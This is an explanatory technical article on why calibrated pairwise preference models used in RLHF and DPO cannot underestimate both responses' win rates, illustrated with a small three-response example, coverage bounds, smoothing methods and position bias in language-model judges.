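# Why calibrated pairwise preference models cannot be conservative in both directions

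## Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons, and the case for pessimism

A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one option to another. Statisticians fit such models to rank sports teams, online players and products. Developers of large language models fit them to pairs of responses that human judges have compared, then train the language model to write responses that the preference model rates highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of the longer sequence of stages used to train current models.

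The estimates rest on limited data, and training steers the language model towards responses they overrate. Designers therefore want estimates that err on the low side, especially for responses that few people have judged. Most preference models cannot do this for both responses in a pair, because they give the two possible outcomes probabilities that sum to one. Lowering the estimate for one response raises it for the other. A model that was conservative in both directions would never overestimate either response's probability of being preferred.

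### Comparisons, win rates and rewards

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response a judge preferred and the response the judge rejected. Developers like this format because people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign consistent scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The developer chooses the prompts and the sources of the responses, so only the judgement comes from outside.

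The win rate, written P(a beats b), is the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b for a given prompt. If the judge has to pick a winner, P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) sum to one. A preference model is complementary if it satisfies this equality by construction. Win rates are also used to evaluate whole language models by comparing their responses with those of a fixed opponent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often the model produces each response.

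The standard complementary model is the one Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every response a number, the reward, and makes the win rate depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any reward gap into a win probability P. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)).

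Pairwise comparisons can identify the gaps between rewards but not their overall level, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves every gap, and so every win rate, unchanged. If a beats b nine times in ten, both responses could be excellent or both could be dreadful. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero or by setting one response's reward to zero.

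The formula also links comparisons that share a response. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.7, then a must beat c with probability 0.778. Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues show that when they do not, fitting the model yields the Bradley–Terry win rates closest to the true ones by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and more data cannot remove the remaining distance. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the win rates was 0.028 when the data followed the model and 0.066 when they did not.

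To fit the rewards, one maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed results:

ℓ(r) = sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Each term in the log-likelihood rises as the winner's reward increases relative to the loser's. Occasional comparisons that the usual loser wins limit the gap between their rewards.

### Three responses and eleven comparisons

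A small dataset shows what happens when no such result exists. Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A beat B in 8 of 10 comparisons, C beat B in their only comparison, and A and C never met. Fix B's reward at zero. The log-likelihood is then

8 log σ(r(A)) + 2 log σ(−r(A)) + log σ(r(C))

The terms in r(A) reach their maximum when σ(r(A)) equals the observed frequency, 0.8, so A's reward is log 4, about 1.39. The term in r(C) has no maximum because it keeps rising towards zero as the reward grows, from −0.31 at a reward of 1 to −0.007 at a reward of 5.

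| Pair | Results | Maximum-likelihood win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 wins in 10 | 0.8 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| C over B | 1 win in 1 | 1 | unbounded |
| C over A | never compared | 1, by implication | unbounded |

A learner that treats these estimates as exact picks C on the basis of one judgement and predicts that C is certain to beat a response with which C has never been compared.

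The condition for a finite fit is that, however the items are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit this condition to Zermelo and Ford. It fails here because neither A nor B has ever beaten C.

Developers can keep the gap finite by penalising large rewards, but the ranking of A and C then depends on the size of the penalty, which the comparisons don't determine. Subtracting 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards of A and C from the log-likelihood gives rewards of 1.63 for C and 1.31 for A, so C still comes first. Doubling the penalty reverses the order, with 1.24 for A and 1.18 for C.

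It is normal in reward modelling for a response to have as thin a record as C's. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models played more than 26,000 matches each on average, with reward modelling, where a response typically takes part in one comparison. A neural network computes rewards from features that many responses share, so it seldom produces an infinite gap. Evidence is then scarce for kinds of response that the comparisons rarely cover, rather than for single responses.

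### From rewards to a policy

A policy, such as a language model, assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. In RLHF, developers start from a model that can already follow instructions, fit a reward model to the preference data, and then adjust the policy so that its responses earn high rewards. They usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting policy, or reference policy. A small β permits a large drift. Developers can also use the reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest reward.

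Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in a reward gap, so one can write the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood in terms of the policy alone and maximise it directly. DPO therefore has the same problem with C. On the eleven comparisons, its objective keeps improving as the policy moves all its probability onto C.

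### Calibration

A preference model is calibrated if, among all comparisons to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out as predicted. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts, where it should rain on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast of rain. The example also shows that calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains 20 per cent of the time on half of those days and 40 per cent of the time on the other half, the forecast is calibrated even though it gives the wrong probability every day.

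For best-of-N sampling, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. Sun and colleagues argue that correct ranking is enough in general, but it is not enough for training with a KL penalty, because stretching the rewards changes the probabilities of the optimal policy. Neither a correct ranking nor calibration on average shows which estimates rest on one comparison and which on a thousand. *RewardUQ* (2026) starts from the observation that standard reward models output a single number and leave this information out, and it provides a framework for comparing reward models that do estimate their own uncertainty.

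### Over-optimisation as a selection effect

Suppose a hundred responses are equally good, and each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the hundred exceeds the true reward by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average, because it is the estimate with the largest error. With ten responses, the excess is about 1.5 standard deviations. Choosing the highest estimate from a larger set therefore selects for larger positive errors as well as for quality.

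Calibration would guard against this if it held for the responses that the search selects. But developers normally check calibration on data resembling the training set, and optimisation leads away from those data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case by fitting a straight line to the outcomes of treatments with strengths from 0 to 1. The fit is calibrated on the historical data and can be made arbitrarily accurate there. The line slopes upwards, so it predicts the best outcome at strength 1, where the real outcome is zero.

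In RLHF the result is over-optimisation, where training against the reward model past a certain point lowers the true quality of the responses. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. It treats the problem as choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, and derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that the safe amount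 of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling a set of 150,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 3 per cent.

DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In experiments by Barla and colleagues on several language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped markedly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not give the best version. Zhang and Ranganath give a reason to expect this. DPO computes its loss on a fixed set of responses, so an update can improve the ranking of those responses while shifting probability towards poor ones outside the set.

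### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism means choosing by a lower bound on value instead of the best estimate. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu et al., 2021) studies a version in which the learner computes, for each action, a lower bound that its true value very probably exceeds, then takes the action with the highest bound. The learner therefore prefers a well-tested action to one with a slightly higher estimate but a much wider margin of error. Response C, for example, may well be the best of the three, but one win is poor grounds for choosing it.

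Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume Bradley–Terry judgements and rewards that are linear in known features. They construct cases in which a policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used. Under the same assumptions, the shortfall of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The maximum-likelihood policy falls short in these cases because the reward estimate converges only in the directions that the data cover, and the policy can choose a response that lies in another direction.

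How much data a learner needs depends on which responses the data contain. For one prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = sum over responses a of π(a)² / π_data(a)

where π_data(a) is the share of response a in the data; with several prompts one takes the average. The coefficient is large when the policy favours responses that the data seldom include. Single-policy coverage asks that it be small for the one policy with which the learner's result is compared, usually the best one. All-policy coverage asks the same of every policy, including policies made up of responses nobody would want.

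The eleven comparisons contain 22 appearances: 10 of A, 11 of B and 1 of C. Always answering with A has a coefficient of 22/10, or 2.2. Always answering with C has a coefficient of 22, the highest of any policy. If a guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, the bound for competing with A depends on A's coefficient of 2.2. If it needs all-policy coverage, the bound depends on the 22, even if A is the only response of interest. In bounds of the kind that Barla and colleagues prove, a coefficient ten times as large requires ten times as much data. They treat single-policy coverage as the gold standard for showing that a method avoids over-optimisation, a standard that plain DPO does not meet.

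Pessimism passes over good responses that happen to lack evidence. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the data contain the best action more than half the time, copying the most frequent action can do better than pessimism. Preference datasets seldom come with that assurance. For A, B and C, the pessimistic choice is to mark C down because it has only one comparison, and pick A. This is harder to do in a complementary model, because cutting P(C beats B) from 1 to 0.6 raises P(B beats C) from 0 to 0.4.

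## Why lowering one win rate raises the other

The trade-off between C and B holds for every pair of responses and every complementary model. Let p be the true probability that a beats b, and let p̂ be a model's estimate of it. If every comparison has a winner, the true probability that b beats a is 1 − p, and a complementary model estimates it as 1 − p̂. The error of that second estimate is

(1 − p̂) − (1 − p) = −(p̂ − p)

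The error in b's estimated win rate is the error in a's with its sign reversed, so an estimate that is 0.1 too low for a is 0.1 too high for b. The model is conservative in both directions only when p̂ equals p.

Barla and colleagues state this limit in section 3.1 of their February 2026 paper, in terms of rewards. They wanted estimated win rates that never exceed the true ones, as a step towards a pessimistic form of DPO. If the estimated reward gap between a and b is smaller than the true gap, the logistic function turns it into a win rate below the truth. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of both gaps, so the estimated gap becomes the larger of the two and the win rate comes out too high. Barla and colleagues call an estimate of this logistic kind "proper" and conclude that they need an improper estimate, a pair of win rates that sum to less than one. (The term has nothing to do with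 improper scoring rules, which are a way of grading forecasts.)

The argument holds for reward-based models in general, not only the logistic one. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the general model as g(r(a) − r(b)), where g is any non-decreasing function with g(z) = 1 − g(−z), such as the logistic function or the cumulative normal distribution. This condition on g makes every such model complementary.

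Tolerating small overestimates helps only a little. If neither win rate may exceed the truth by more than 0.05, p̂ must lie within 0.05 of p, so the model must still be nearly exact. C's single win over B is far too little evidence for that. A response that beats B only one time in twenty still has a 5 per cent chance of winning a single comparison, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, C's true win rate over B could be anything from 0.05 to 1. Whatever pair of complementary win rates the developer picks, one of them could be too high by at least 0.475, half the width of that range.

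### Caution on average

A developer might settle for a property weaker than calibration, requiring only that the first-named response win at least a fraction p of the comparisons in which the model gives it probability p. A weather forecaster can meet this standard by understating the chance of rain every day, as long as nobody checks the implied forecasts of dry weather. In a preference model, the implied forecasts are the second response's predicted win rates, and they have to meet the same standard.

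To see what follows, count every comparison twice, once with each response named first. Let f(p) be the fraction of comparisons at level p that the first-named response wins. Swapping the names turns a prediction of p into one of 1 − p and a win into a loss. The comparisons at level 1 − p are therefore the comparisons at level p with the names swapped, and

f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p)

If a complementary model is cautious at every level, then f(p) ≥ p for every p. Applying this at 1 − p gives 1 − f(p) ≥ 1 − p, or f(p) ≤ p. Both inequalities hold only if f(p) = p, so the model is exactly calibrated and has no margin of caution.

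Suppose a model gives the first-named response a 0.7 chance of winning each of 1,000 comparisons, and that response wins 800 of them. The model looks cautious because it underestimated the win rate. With the names swapped, the model predicts 0.3 for the same comparisons, but the first-named response now wins only 200, so the prediction is an overestimate. Over both orders, any complementary model's predictions average one half, and so do the results, which means that underestimates at some predicted probabilities always come with overestimates at others.

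The appendix to *RewardUQ* describes the same symmetry in calibration curves, which plot observed frequency against predicted probability. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. A preference model's curve is unchanged by a 180-degree rotation about the point (0.5, 0.5), so it cannot lie above the diagonal everywhere, as a cautious model's curve would have to. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, lying above it for predictions below one half and below it for the rest. An underconfident model has an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal for predictions below one half and above it for the rest.

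*RewardUQ* also examines models that give each win rate a lower and an upper bound. It measures how far the lower bounds exceed the observed frequencies and how far the upper bounds fall below them. The two errors are identical because a lower bound on P(a beats b) is one minus an upper bound on P(b beats a). Swapping a and b therefore turns the one-sided test of the lower bound into a test of the upper bound, so a lower bound can pass its test without being exact.

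The symmetry appears only when the evaluator counts both orders of each pair. If the evaluator always lists the model's favourite first, an underconfident model looks cautious.

### Errors that calibration hides

A calibrated preference model, like the calibrated rain forecast described earlier, can be wrong about every pair. Suppose a model gives the first response a 0.7 chance of winning in two equally common kinds of pair. The first response wins 90 per cent of the time in one kind and 50 per cent in the other. Overall it wins 70 per cent of the time, so the model is calibrated. But the model overestimates the first response's win rate by 0.2 in the even pairs, and overestimates the second's in the lopsided pairs, where it predicts 0.3 and the true rate is 0.1. Every misjudged pair has one overestimated response, and we cannot tell which one from the model's average calibration.

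Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the resulting error, which they call grouping loss, in *Beyond calibration*. Under squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, which is 0.04 in this example. They show that a calibrated classifier can have the highest possible accuracy even when every one of its scores differs from the true probability, as long as each score is on the same side of one half as the true probability.

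The true probabilities are usually unobservable, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases that share a score into regions and compare outcome frequencies across them. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Training a policy against a preference model causes this kind of distribution shift.

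### Which premises matter

Both proofs assume that the true win rates sum to one, which is false when comparisons can end without a winner. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,738 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The judges preferred answer a in 2,771 cases and answer b in 2,659. They called 814 pairs a tie and rejected both answers in 1,494. Cai and colleagues drop the last two groups before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which allows only wins and losses.

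Across all comparisons, a wins 36 per cent and b wins 34 per cent, and the rest are ties. When ties are excluded, a wins 51 per cent and b wins 49 per cent. Anyone who uses these higher figures as forecasts for all comparisons overestimates both win rates by about 15 percentage points. In general, if a comparison has no winner with probability t, a complementary model's errors in the two orders sum to t instead of zero. The possibility of ties therefore makes such a model less conservative.

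A model with a third outcome, a tie, can lower both win rates by assigning some probability to it, but records of forced choices don't determine how much. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that such records are compatible with any tie probability from zero up to, but not including, one.

The proofs also assume that the model produces a single win rate for each pair and subtracts it from one to get the other. The limit does not apply to a model that reports a range for each win rate, because the lower ends of the two ranges can sum to less than one.

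This trade-off does not depend on rewards or transitivity. Some preference models take both responses as input and can give any win rate to any pair. Such a model might assign a win rate of 0.8 to A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no set of rewards can reproduce. The two win rates for each pair still sum to one. On the eleven comparisons, dropping the rewards removes the implied certainty that C beats A, so the developer can enter any value for that pair. But entering 0.2 for C over A means entering 0.8 for A over C, even though nobody has compared the two.

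Averaging an ensemble, a group of models trained separately, doesn't make the win rates conservative in both directions either. Suppose three models give C win rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 against B. The average is 0.7 for C over B and 0.3 for B over C, so the two still sum to 1. Averaging the rewards instead, as the ensembles in *RewardUQ* do, produces a single reward function, and its win rates also sum to 1. The same is true after subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each reward. Lowering C's reward lowers its win rate against every other response and raises theirs against C.

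If we instead take the lowest of the three estimates in each order, the win rates become 0.5 for C and 0.1 for B. These sum to 0.6, so the estimate is improper, but it is conservative in both directions if the true win rate of C over B lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Barla and colleagues use a related minimum over an ensemble, combined with ties.

### Shrinking towards one half

Developers often make a preference model more cautious by moving its predictions away from 0 and 1. One simple way is to add an imaginary win for each side, which gives the estimate (wins + 1) / (n + 2) after n comparisons. If all win rates were equally plausible beforehand, this estimate is their average, weighted by how probable each makes the observed data. The table compares it with some other adjustments for the eleven comparisons.

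| Win rate | Observed frequency | One win added per side | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Temperature 2 | Robust loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.875 |
| B over A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the imaginary wins lowers A's estimated win rate against B by only 0.05, because A's ten real comparisons outweigh the two imaginary ones. C's estimate falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67. A's estimate is now higher than C's, which is the order a pessimist would want. But B's estimated win rate over C rises from 0 to 0.33. If C actually beats B nine times in ten, B's true win rate is 0.1, so the estimate is 0.23 too high.

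Shrinkage also treats a lack of evidence as evidence that two responses are evenly matched. Applied pair by pair, the rule gives C a win rate of 0.5 over A, although the two have never been compared. B's win rate over A is 0.25, based on ten comparisons. A learner choosing a response to compete with A would therefore pick C over B. C might be the better choice, but 0.5 is not a lower bound on its chance of beating A. Shrinkage lowers an untested response's win rate against opponents it seemed likely to beat and raises it against opponents it seemed likely to lose to.

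#### Label smoothing and "conservative DPO"

Label smoothing builds the shrinkage into the training objective. Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 as "conservative DPO". In the account of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, the developer supposes that a fraction ε of the recorded preferences are the wrong way round, and minimises

−(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

where the gap is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities supply the rewards. Each comparison now counts as 1 − ε of a win for the recorded winner and ε of a win for the loser.

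Smoothing changes the gradient, which determines how fast training changes the gap. In plain DPO, the push towards a larger gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is never zero, so the gap grows without limit. With smoothing, the push is proportional to 1 − ε − σ(gap), which reaches zero when the predicted win rate is 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the gap between C's reward and B's therefore settles at log 9, or about 2.2.

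If a response wins a fraction f of its comparisons with another, the smoothed estimate is ε + (1 − 2ε)f. This doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so when ε is 0.1, one win in one comparison and a thousand wins in a thousand both give 0.9. C stays ahead of A for every ε below one half, so conservative DPO does not correct for how few comparisons C has. It also raises the estimates of bad responses, because a response that loses every comparison still gets a win rate of ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, which would give such a response a win rate of between 5 and 20 per cent.

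*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises the separate objection that a policy trained with conservative DPO can fit the data accurately and still assign its highest probabilities to low-reward responses.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the estimates. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true win rate of 0.875 produces an observed rate of 0.8. Undoing the errors therefore means moving A's estimate up, while conservative DPO moves it down to 0.74. Their own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the swapped term and rescales the result:

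[−(1 − ε) log σ(gap) + ε log σ(−gap)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random label errors, the robust loss equals the loss on correct labels. It raises A to 0.875, lowers B to 0.125 and leaves C's gap unbounded. The robust loss withstood label noise better than conservative DPO in experiments on generating positive film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Those experiments didn't test how either loss handles a response with few labels.

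The two losses have shared a setting in TRL, an open-source training library. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the argument "label_smoothing", a number between 0 and 0.5, as the noise rate for conservative DPO. The current page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists it as the probability of a flipped label for the robust loss. A developer who raises this number to make the model more cautious may move the win rates toward 50% or away from it, depending on the loss.

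#### Temperature scaling and noisy rewards

Temperature scaling divides every reward gap by a constant T after training. Developers usually choose T to improve calibration on held-out comparisons, and a value above one reduces overconfidence. With T = 2, A's win rate over B falls to 0.67 and B's rises to 0.33. C's infinite gap stays infinite. The ranking of responses doesn't change, because T is the same for every gap.

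In training with a KL penalty, dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying the penalty β by T, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio r/β. This keeps the policy closer to its starting point everywhere, including where the data are plentiful.

Other reward models predict a variance for each reward as well as a mean. The appendix to *RewardUQ* explains that averaging the logistic function over normally distributed noise flattens it, and with enough noise every win rate approaches 0.5. Without noise, a reward gap of 2 gives a win rate of 0.88. If the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the win rate is about 0.72. This approach can pull win rates toward 0.5 more for uncertain pairs than for certain ones, which a single temperature cannot do. But it still raises the less preferred response's win rate by as much as it lowers the other's.

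### Judges whose verdicts depend on the order

Language models often replace human judges, and their verdicts can change when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25 per cent of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44 per cent with Qwen3-4B and 76 per cent with Llama3-8B.

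Two win rates from such a judge need not sum to one. Cai and colleagues describe the effect with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that goes back to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. It adds a constant k for the position:

log-odds that a beats b = r(a) − r(b) + k, if a comes first
log-odds that a beats b = r(a) − r(b) − k, if a comes second

A positive k favours the response in the first position, and a negative k favours the one in the second. Suppose A would beat B 80 per cent of the time without position bias, and an evaluator estimates each response's win rate by putting that response first. A judge with k = −1 then prefers A 60 per cent of the time when A comes first, and B 8 per cent of the time when B comes first. Both figures are below the unbiased rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and they sum to 68 per cent instead of 100. The result looks just like an improper estimate that is conservative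 in both directions.

Whether the win rates look conservative depends on where the evaluator puts the responses. If the evaluator always puts the response of interest second, the same judge gives A a win rate of 92 per cent and B 40 per cent, and both figures are too high. The bias also varies between judges. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 language models and found position effects that differed widely in size and direction.

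The strength of the bias can differ even between closely related models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. In the order-effect model, k does not depend on how much evidence there is about a pair, so it is the same for A and B, which have ten human comparisons, as for C and B, which have one.

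Once the evaluator fixes the order, the original proof applies again. When A comes first, the judge with k = −1 prefers A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40. A complementary model that underestimates one of these probabilities overestimates the other.

Using both orders makes it possible to remove the bias. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this kind of model, the log-odds from both orders determine the preference and the position effect, which one order alone cannot separate. In the example, the log-odds that A beats B are 0.39 when A comes first and 2.39 when it comes second. Half their sum is 1.39, the reward gap, and half their difference is −1, the position effect. The corrected win rates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which sum to one.

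Averaging the win rates over the two orders also brings their sum back to 1, at 0.76 and 0.24. Cai and colleagues point out that such averages generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry rewards. They stress that a language model can still disagree with people after the correction, so they use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust its preferences.

A verdict that changes with the order is evidence that the two responses are close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest for such pairs. The order-effect model gives the same result, since the favoured response changes with the order only if the reward gap is smaller than the position effect. An evaluator could reasonably record such a pair as a tie, but closeness in quality is different from a lack of evidence. A judge may reverse itself on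 two responses that thousands of people have compared, and it may prefer C to B in both orders even though only one person has compared them.

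## Pessimism measured against a fixed reference response

A learner sometimes needs caution in only one direction. Suppose a company already answers a prompt with response B and would replace it only with something people prefer. The decision depends on the probability that the new response beats B. If the company underestimates that probability, it may keep B for too long, but it will not switch to something worse. A complementary model that underestimates the new response's chance of winning overestimates B's by the same amount, but this is acceptable because the company wants to err toward keeping B.

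### Testing A and C against B

With B as the default in the eleven comparisons, C won its only comparison and A won eight of ten. At 80 per cent confidence, the standard lower bound on a response's win rate is the smallest rate that would give it at least a one in five chance of matching or beating its observed record. C's lower bound is 0.20, since its record is a single win. A's is 0.62, because a response that beats B 62 per cent of the time has a one in five chance of winning at least eight comparisons out of ten.

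| Challenger | Record against B | Lower bound, 80% confidence | Lower bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 wins in 10 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 win in 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

At 80 per cent confidence only A's bound exceeds one half, so A replaces B, but at 97.5 per cent neither bound does and B stays. The decision changes at about 94.5 per cent, because a response evenly matched with B would win at least eight of ten comparisons 5.5 per cent of the time. C would need two more wins without a loss to replace B at 80 per cent confidence, and five more at 97.5 per cent.

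A complementary model can produce these estimates. If it gives A a win rate of 0.62, it gives B 0.38, well above the 0.20 that B achieved. This overestimate does no harm because the company uses it only to decide whether to leave B in place.

### Lower bounds on rewards and on gaps

Using lower bounds on rewards can still overestimate a win rate. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and a learner gives them lower bounds of 0.9 and −2. Both bounds are correct, but they imply a gap of 2.9 when the true gap is 1, and a win rate of 0.95 when the true win rate is 0.73, because the learner underestimated the worse response by more. A valid lower bound on the gap is the lower bound on the first reward minus an upper bound on the second.

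Fixing B's reward at zero removes this problem for comparisons with B, because a bound on A's reward is then also a bound on the gap between A and B. At 80 per cent confidence, the lower bounds are 0.49 for A and −1.39 for C. The problem returns when the learner compares A with C, a pair nobody has compared directly. Subtracting C's bound from A's gives a gap of 1.87 and a win rate of 0.87 for A, but the data put no upper limit on C's reward and therefore no lower limit on the gap. The two bounds show which challenger has the stronger case for replacing B, but they should not be used to predict how A would do against C.

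### Why maximising a lower bound works

Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let J(π) = V(π) − V(π_ref) be its improvement over a reference policy. In the example the reference policy always answers with B. In RLHF it is usually the starting language model. Suppose the learner has a lower bound L(π) that does not exceed J(π) for any policy it might choose, and it picks the policy π̂ with the highest bound. Let π* be any policy we would like it to match. Then

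J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because L is a lower bound
L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), because π̂ has the highest bound

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

If the learner does not overestimate other policies, the shortfall is at most the amount by which it underestimates π*, however much it underestimates the others. This is why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage.

If the bound is an estimate minus a margin of error w(π), the right-hand side is at most 2w(π*). A greedy learner, which picks the policy with the highest estimate, can fall short by as much as w(π*) + w(π̂). The second margin is that of the policy the learner selected, which the data may hardly cover. The pessimistic learner is also never worse than the reference, because the reference's improvement over itself is exactly zero and the policy the pessimistic learner selects has a bound at least that high.

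If A's true win rate over B is 0.8, its reward is 1.39 and its lower bound of 0.49 is 0.90 too low. The guarantee therefore allows a shortfall of 0.90 relative to A, although the learner picks A and loses nothing. The guarantee relative to C is much weaker. If C's true reward is 3, its lower bound is 4.39 too low, and the learner gives up 1.61 by choosing A.

The lower bounds must all hold together, or the learner may select a policy whose bound happens to be too high. A's and C's results are independent, so if each bound holds with 80 per cent confidence, both hold with a probability of at least 64 per cent. With a hundred challengers, a developer who wants 80 per cent confidence overall can set each bound at 99.8 per cent confidence.

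### Why rewards need an anchor

The proof uses lower bounds on improvement over a reference response because lower bounds on the rewards themselves would be uninformative. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the lower bound on every response's reward would be minus infinity.

Restricting rewards to a range, say from −5 to 5, makes the bounds finite but doesn't solve the problem. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the eleven comparisons are consistent with a reward of −5 for any of the three responses, so all three tie and B is no longer the default. When rewards are measured relative to B, the lower bounds are 0 for B, −0.22 for A and −3.66 for C, so B remains the default.

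The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, which brought this idea to learning from human comparisons in 2023, includes such an anchor. It describes each response by a list of numerical features φ, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and estimates the weights θ by maximum likelihood. It then considers all weights close enough to the estimate and takes the lowest value that any of them gives the policy. The result is

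L(π) = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f × ‖φ(π) − v‖

where φ(π) is the policy's average feature list, v is the reference vector and f is a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The norm ‖·‖ is large in directions that the comparisons seldom cover. Subtracting v shifts every estimated reward equally but changes the penalties.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the weight on the second feature, since the first feature is the same for both. Without a reference vector, the penalty for the first response is about 100 when the smoothing constant in the norm is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the constant approaches zero. With the second response as the reference, the shared feature cancels and the penalty is at most 1.

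The choice of reference can change which response the learner picks. If A, B and C each have a feature of their own and B is the reference, the norm is √(11/10), or 1.05, for A and √11, or 3.32, for C, so C's penalty is about three times A's. If C is the reference, its penalty is zero, while the norm is 3.48 for A and 3.32 for B. C also has the highest estimated reward, so the pessimistic learner would then pick C, even though it has only one comparison. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which here is B's.

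They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for data with comparable coverage. The margin f grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because comparisons between very unequal responses nearly always have the same result and so reveal little about the size of the reward gap. They concede that the algorithm may not be directly usable for neural networks, and suggest approximations.

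#### Centring on the data

The anchor can also be an average. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the data-collecting policy's responses to the same prompt. This leaves the reward gaps between responses to a prompt unchanged and removes anything that shifts all their scores together, such as a generous rater.

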